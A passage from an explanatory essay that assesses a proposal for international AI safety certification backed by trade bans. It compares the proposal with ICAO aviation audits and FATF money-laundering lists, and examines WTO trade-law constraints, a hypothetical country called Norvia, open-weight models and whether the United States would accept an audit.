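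Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring a country to write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Sanctions usually fail because each government would rather leave enforcement to others. Under this rule the ban would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an uncertified country would have to change its law. They admit that such an agreement would be harder to start and could unravel if one important market left.

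### How a country loses flights

Civil aviation is the closest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards. ICAO began mandatory audits in January 1999 because of widespread concern about weak national oversight, and had audited 187 members by January 2025.

The auditors work through a list of questions about the country's laws, staff, licensing and inspections, but do not inspect airlines themselves. The score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Many governments still lack trained staff. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives a score of 63.21 per cent for qualified technical staff, and mentions ten audit activities that states asked to postpone.

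If a country lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and tells all its members. It cannot ground airlines, so each government decides how to respond.

Thailand received such a finding on 20 March 2015. ICAO informed governments before the public, and Japan soon blocked new flights from Thailand, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015). Within days, China and South Korea did the same and Singapore increased its inspections of Thai aircraft, according to AIN's *Thai Carriers Subject to Checks after ICAO Safety Audit* (2015). In June, after Thailand had missed a 90-day deadline to improve, ICAO publicly flagged the country. JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) reported Thai Airways' reply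 that it kept to the highest safety standards regardless of the auditors' view of the regulator. An AI developer with good safety practices could similarly object to being penalized for its country's poor regulation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign regulators itself, and it lowered Thailand to Category 2 later in 2015. Under FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any with their own aircraft and crews. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore its top rating until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Satisfying ICAO was therefore not enough to regain full access to the American market.

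The EU also bans airlines, but losing access to a rich market does not make a country improve quickly. In June 2026 the EU's list had 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose authorities it considered too weak, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). That month the EU removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list, crediting the country with 20 years of progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

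Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that audits improve safety, because audits started only in 1999 and aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The rules on money laundering started with a much smaller group. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) with the European Commission and eight other countries at its 1989 summit in Paris, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. In 1990 the FATF published 40 recommendations, which are not a treaty. According to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*, it now has 40 members, and other countries take part through regional groups.

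Teams of experts from other countries review each country's laws and check whether its authorities achieve eleven practical outcomes, according to the Dutch central bank, DNB. The FATF then publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under its supervision, and a "black list" of countries against which it asks other governments to take precautions or countermeasures.

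On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the black list. The US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to take the changes into account. The FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reforms, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

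The table compares the two systems with the proposal.

| | Civil aviation | Money laundering | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | ICAO, which has 193 member states | The FATF's members | The IAIO, with regulators and companies |
| **Who checks the country** | ICAO, and sometimes other governments | Experts from other countries | The IAIO, and possibly other governments |
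| **What the country risks** | A safety concern that ICAO reports to all members | A place on a public list | Losing its certificate |
| **Who applies the pressure** | Governments that restrict airlines | Banks, investors and governments | Members that ban imports and exports |

### Did the lists change anything?

Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that banks around the world move business away from listed countries. The banks in those countries then lobby their governments for stricter laws, and compliance improves.

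Some evidence supports the first part of this account. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that grey-listing caused a large fall in the money flowing into the listed country.

Other researchers are less sure. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, called the evidence mixed and re-ran the models that were supposed to confirm that investors were leaving listed countries. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found links between listing and worse economic figures mainly from 2008 to 2015, with some links to better figures later. It also warned against treating correlation as proof of impact.

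Countries did change their laws. Trager and colleagues cite figures that put compliance with the FATF's recommendations at 76 per cent of countries in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but they acknowledge that it is much harder to say whether criminals laundered less money. An AI version might likewise produce many new testing laws without anyone knowing whether models had become safer.

Listed countries have complained that politics influences the lists. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, accused India of using the FATF against it, and in 2021 India's foreign minister took credit for keeping Pakistan on the list. The FATF has also listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, so it does not use the lists only against outsiders. But powerful countries are better at avoiding being listed. The European Commission draws up a separate EU list of high-risk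 countries, and in 2019 it proposed one that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments protested, and the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list.

### What trade law would allow

Import bans could break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* obliges governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose (Locks, 2023). A safety regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another country can try to rebut this. A shared AI test would therefore be easier to defend if it counted as an international standard.

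A test written by a closed group probably would not count as an international standard. The WTO's committee on technical barriers has adopted six principles for such standards, including that all WTO members may take part at every stage. In 2012, in a dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection scheme as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. The Network's guide, which ten governments wrote, would face the same difficulty. Its members could still use it, but they would lose the presumption. They could solve this by taking the guide to ISO and the IEC, or by opening the group to any country that wants to join.

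The agreement also requires governments to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. It encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. Because each government judges equivalence itself, the requirement puts little pressure on governments that are reluctant to accept foreign results.

A ban on a whole country's products is harder to defend than a ban on unsafe products. The United States once barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against how the ban was applied, partly because American officials demanded essentially the same rules that American boats followed and rejected shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country had no certificate. The United States began to accept comparable programmes and won a second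 case in 2001. The IAIO's members would be safer from legal challenge if they accepted different national laws that worked equally well, and admitted safe models from uncertified countries. But each safe model they admitted from an uncertified country would reduce the pressure on that country's government to regulate its other models.

To justify a ban on safety grounds, a government may have to show that the ban is necessary. WTO judges consider how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass if they reduce the risks effectively, but that is hard to show while the tests are this new. A country facing a ban could also propose testing its models when they arrive as a milder measure.

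A government could instead rely on the security exception, which lets it take action it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review such claims, but the United States maintains that each country decides for itself. The exception is easier to justify for a model that can attack power stations than for one that handles customer service. Enforcement has also weakened because the Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing.

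It is also unclear which rules apply to AI. The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, such as a car with a built-in speech model. A chatbot on a website is probably a service, which would fall under a separate WTO agreement. Under that agreement, a country's duties depend partly on which markets it promised to open. Downloaded model weights do not fit neatly into either category.

*Navigating the AI frontier* reports that governments already bring their AI rules to the committee on technical barriers. *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) describes the committee as a forum where countries can examine each other's plans early. A government could use it to object to an AI test before losing any trade.

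### An invented country with one developer

Norvia, a hypothetical small country with no law on AI testing, is home to one company that trains advanced models. The IAIO refuses to certify Norvia. Member countries then ban the company's chatbot and any car or medical device that contains its models, and stop selling it chips.

Suppose the company earns €100 million a year in profit, 60 per cent of it in member countries, and a testing law would cost the company and the government a combined €20 million a year. Staying out would cost €60 million a year in lost profit, so Norvia has good reason to pass the law. If members accounted for only 10 per cent of the profit, staying out would cost €10 million, which is less than the cost of the law. Assuming equal profit margins everywhere, the threat works on these figures only if members buy at least a fifth of what the company sells, though the loss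 of chips would add to the pressure.

Norvia passes a licensing law and asks the IAIO to inspect the company, because it has no specialists of its own. The auditors check that a Norvian official can actually refuse a licence or punish a violation. Once certified, Norvia must also ban AI from uncertified countries. If its hospitals use software built on a Chinese open-weight model and China has no certificate, they may have to replace it. For some countries, this would be a bigger burden than the testing law.

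### Models that arrive as files

Officials can stop an airline's plane when it lands, but anyone can download an open-weight model without passing through a border check. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to develop further.

Members could still act against companies that sell products built on an uncertified model. They could borrow a method from the timber trade, where auditors follow wood through the whole supply chain because certified and uncertified planks look alike. Software companies would similarly have to document the models they use, and some would hide them. American officials already struggle to find out where businesses use Chinese models.

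Withholding chips takes effect before there is a model file to copy. Thousands of chips are harder to hide than a download, but withholding them would have less effect on a country that makes its own or has a stockpile. Better algorithms also reduce the number of calculations needed to train a model of the same ability, so the IAIO would have to keep lowering its threshold.

The plan could help most with open-weight models if the developer's own country belonged to it and required tests before publication. Chinese membership is therefore very important, because without it members would have to keep some of the world's most widely used models out of their markets after anyone could download them.

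### Would the United States accept an audit?

The United States would currently fail the standard that Trager and colleagues outline. They want mandatory licences, which the American executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise. Auditors would also want to see how American agencies test models, but the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

The proposal includes several measures to address the fear of losing secrets. Auditors would not enter developers' laboratories. Governments could share sensitive findings in private briefings, as they do with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA also reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAIO could do the same for AI. The United States could also maintain its own inspections of other countries, as the FAA does.

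These are good answers for a government that worries about spies, but they are less persuasive to one that does not want foreigners to judge its laws at all. The United States does accept ICAO audits of its aviation regulator, but the proposal acknowledges that the interests of powerful countries are more closely aligned in aviation than in AI.

If the United States refused, the other members would have to ban American AI or exempt it. A ban is hard to imagine, since European leaders asked for more access to American models at the Evian summit in June 2026. An exemption would confirm what listed countries say about the FATF, that the rules apply mainly to weak countries.

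The paper also discusses a club of like-minded countries, which could start sooner and share secrets more easily but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. The American-led coalition that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed at Evian resembles such a club. It would avoid an American refusal but probably leave China out.

### Penalties based on young tests

Enforcement would require someone to decide what counts as unsafe, and AI testers still get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. A country that lost its supply of chips over such a difference would be right to object. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models for the test. These are good reasons not to attach trade penalties to current scores.

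Governments have some reason to enforce shared standards before the tests are perfect. If developers can skip the tests without penalty, a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one abroad, and governments may compete by weakening their rules. Auditors can also assess a regulator without exact test scores, by asking whether the law requires tests, whether the regulator employs people who understand them, and whether it has ever refused a licence. ICAO's auditors ask similar questions about aviation.

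However, a country could pass such an audit and still approve a dangerous model. The FATF faced a similar problem with laws that countries passed but did not enforce, so it began examining results too, such as investigations and confiscated money. AI regulators do not yet have a comparable record to examine.

ICAO and the FATF both introduced pressure slowly. ICAO's founding treaty dates from 1944, and its mandatory audits began 55 years later. The FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, ten years after its recommendations. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the AI regime within six months of a summit. That may be possible, since ICAO's founders negotiated their treaty in about a month. Agreement on what the tests mean will take longer, and Trager and colleagues propose binding standards only where enough consensus exists.

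A later plan relies more heavily on the tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty with strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause would address a dangerous model without punishing the rest of a country's industry. But a false alarm could stop a safe project, and governments would have to give the institutes a power that almost no institute has today.

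Governments have been more cautious. Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027 includes independent checks, but the topics it has announced do not include trade penalties. If governments want penalties soon, they could begin by penalizing conduct that is easy to prove, such as releasing an advanced model without any outside test or hiding the results. They could also reward certified countries by accepting their test reports, which would give developers in countries like Norvia a reason to want a testing law before anyone threatens a ban.
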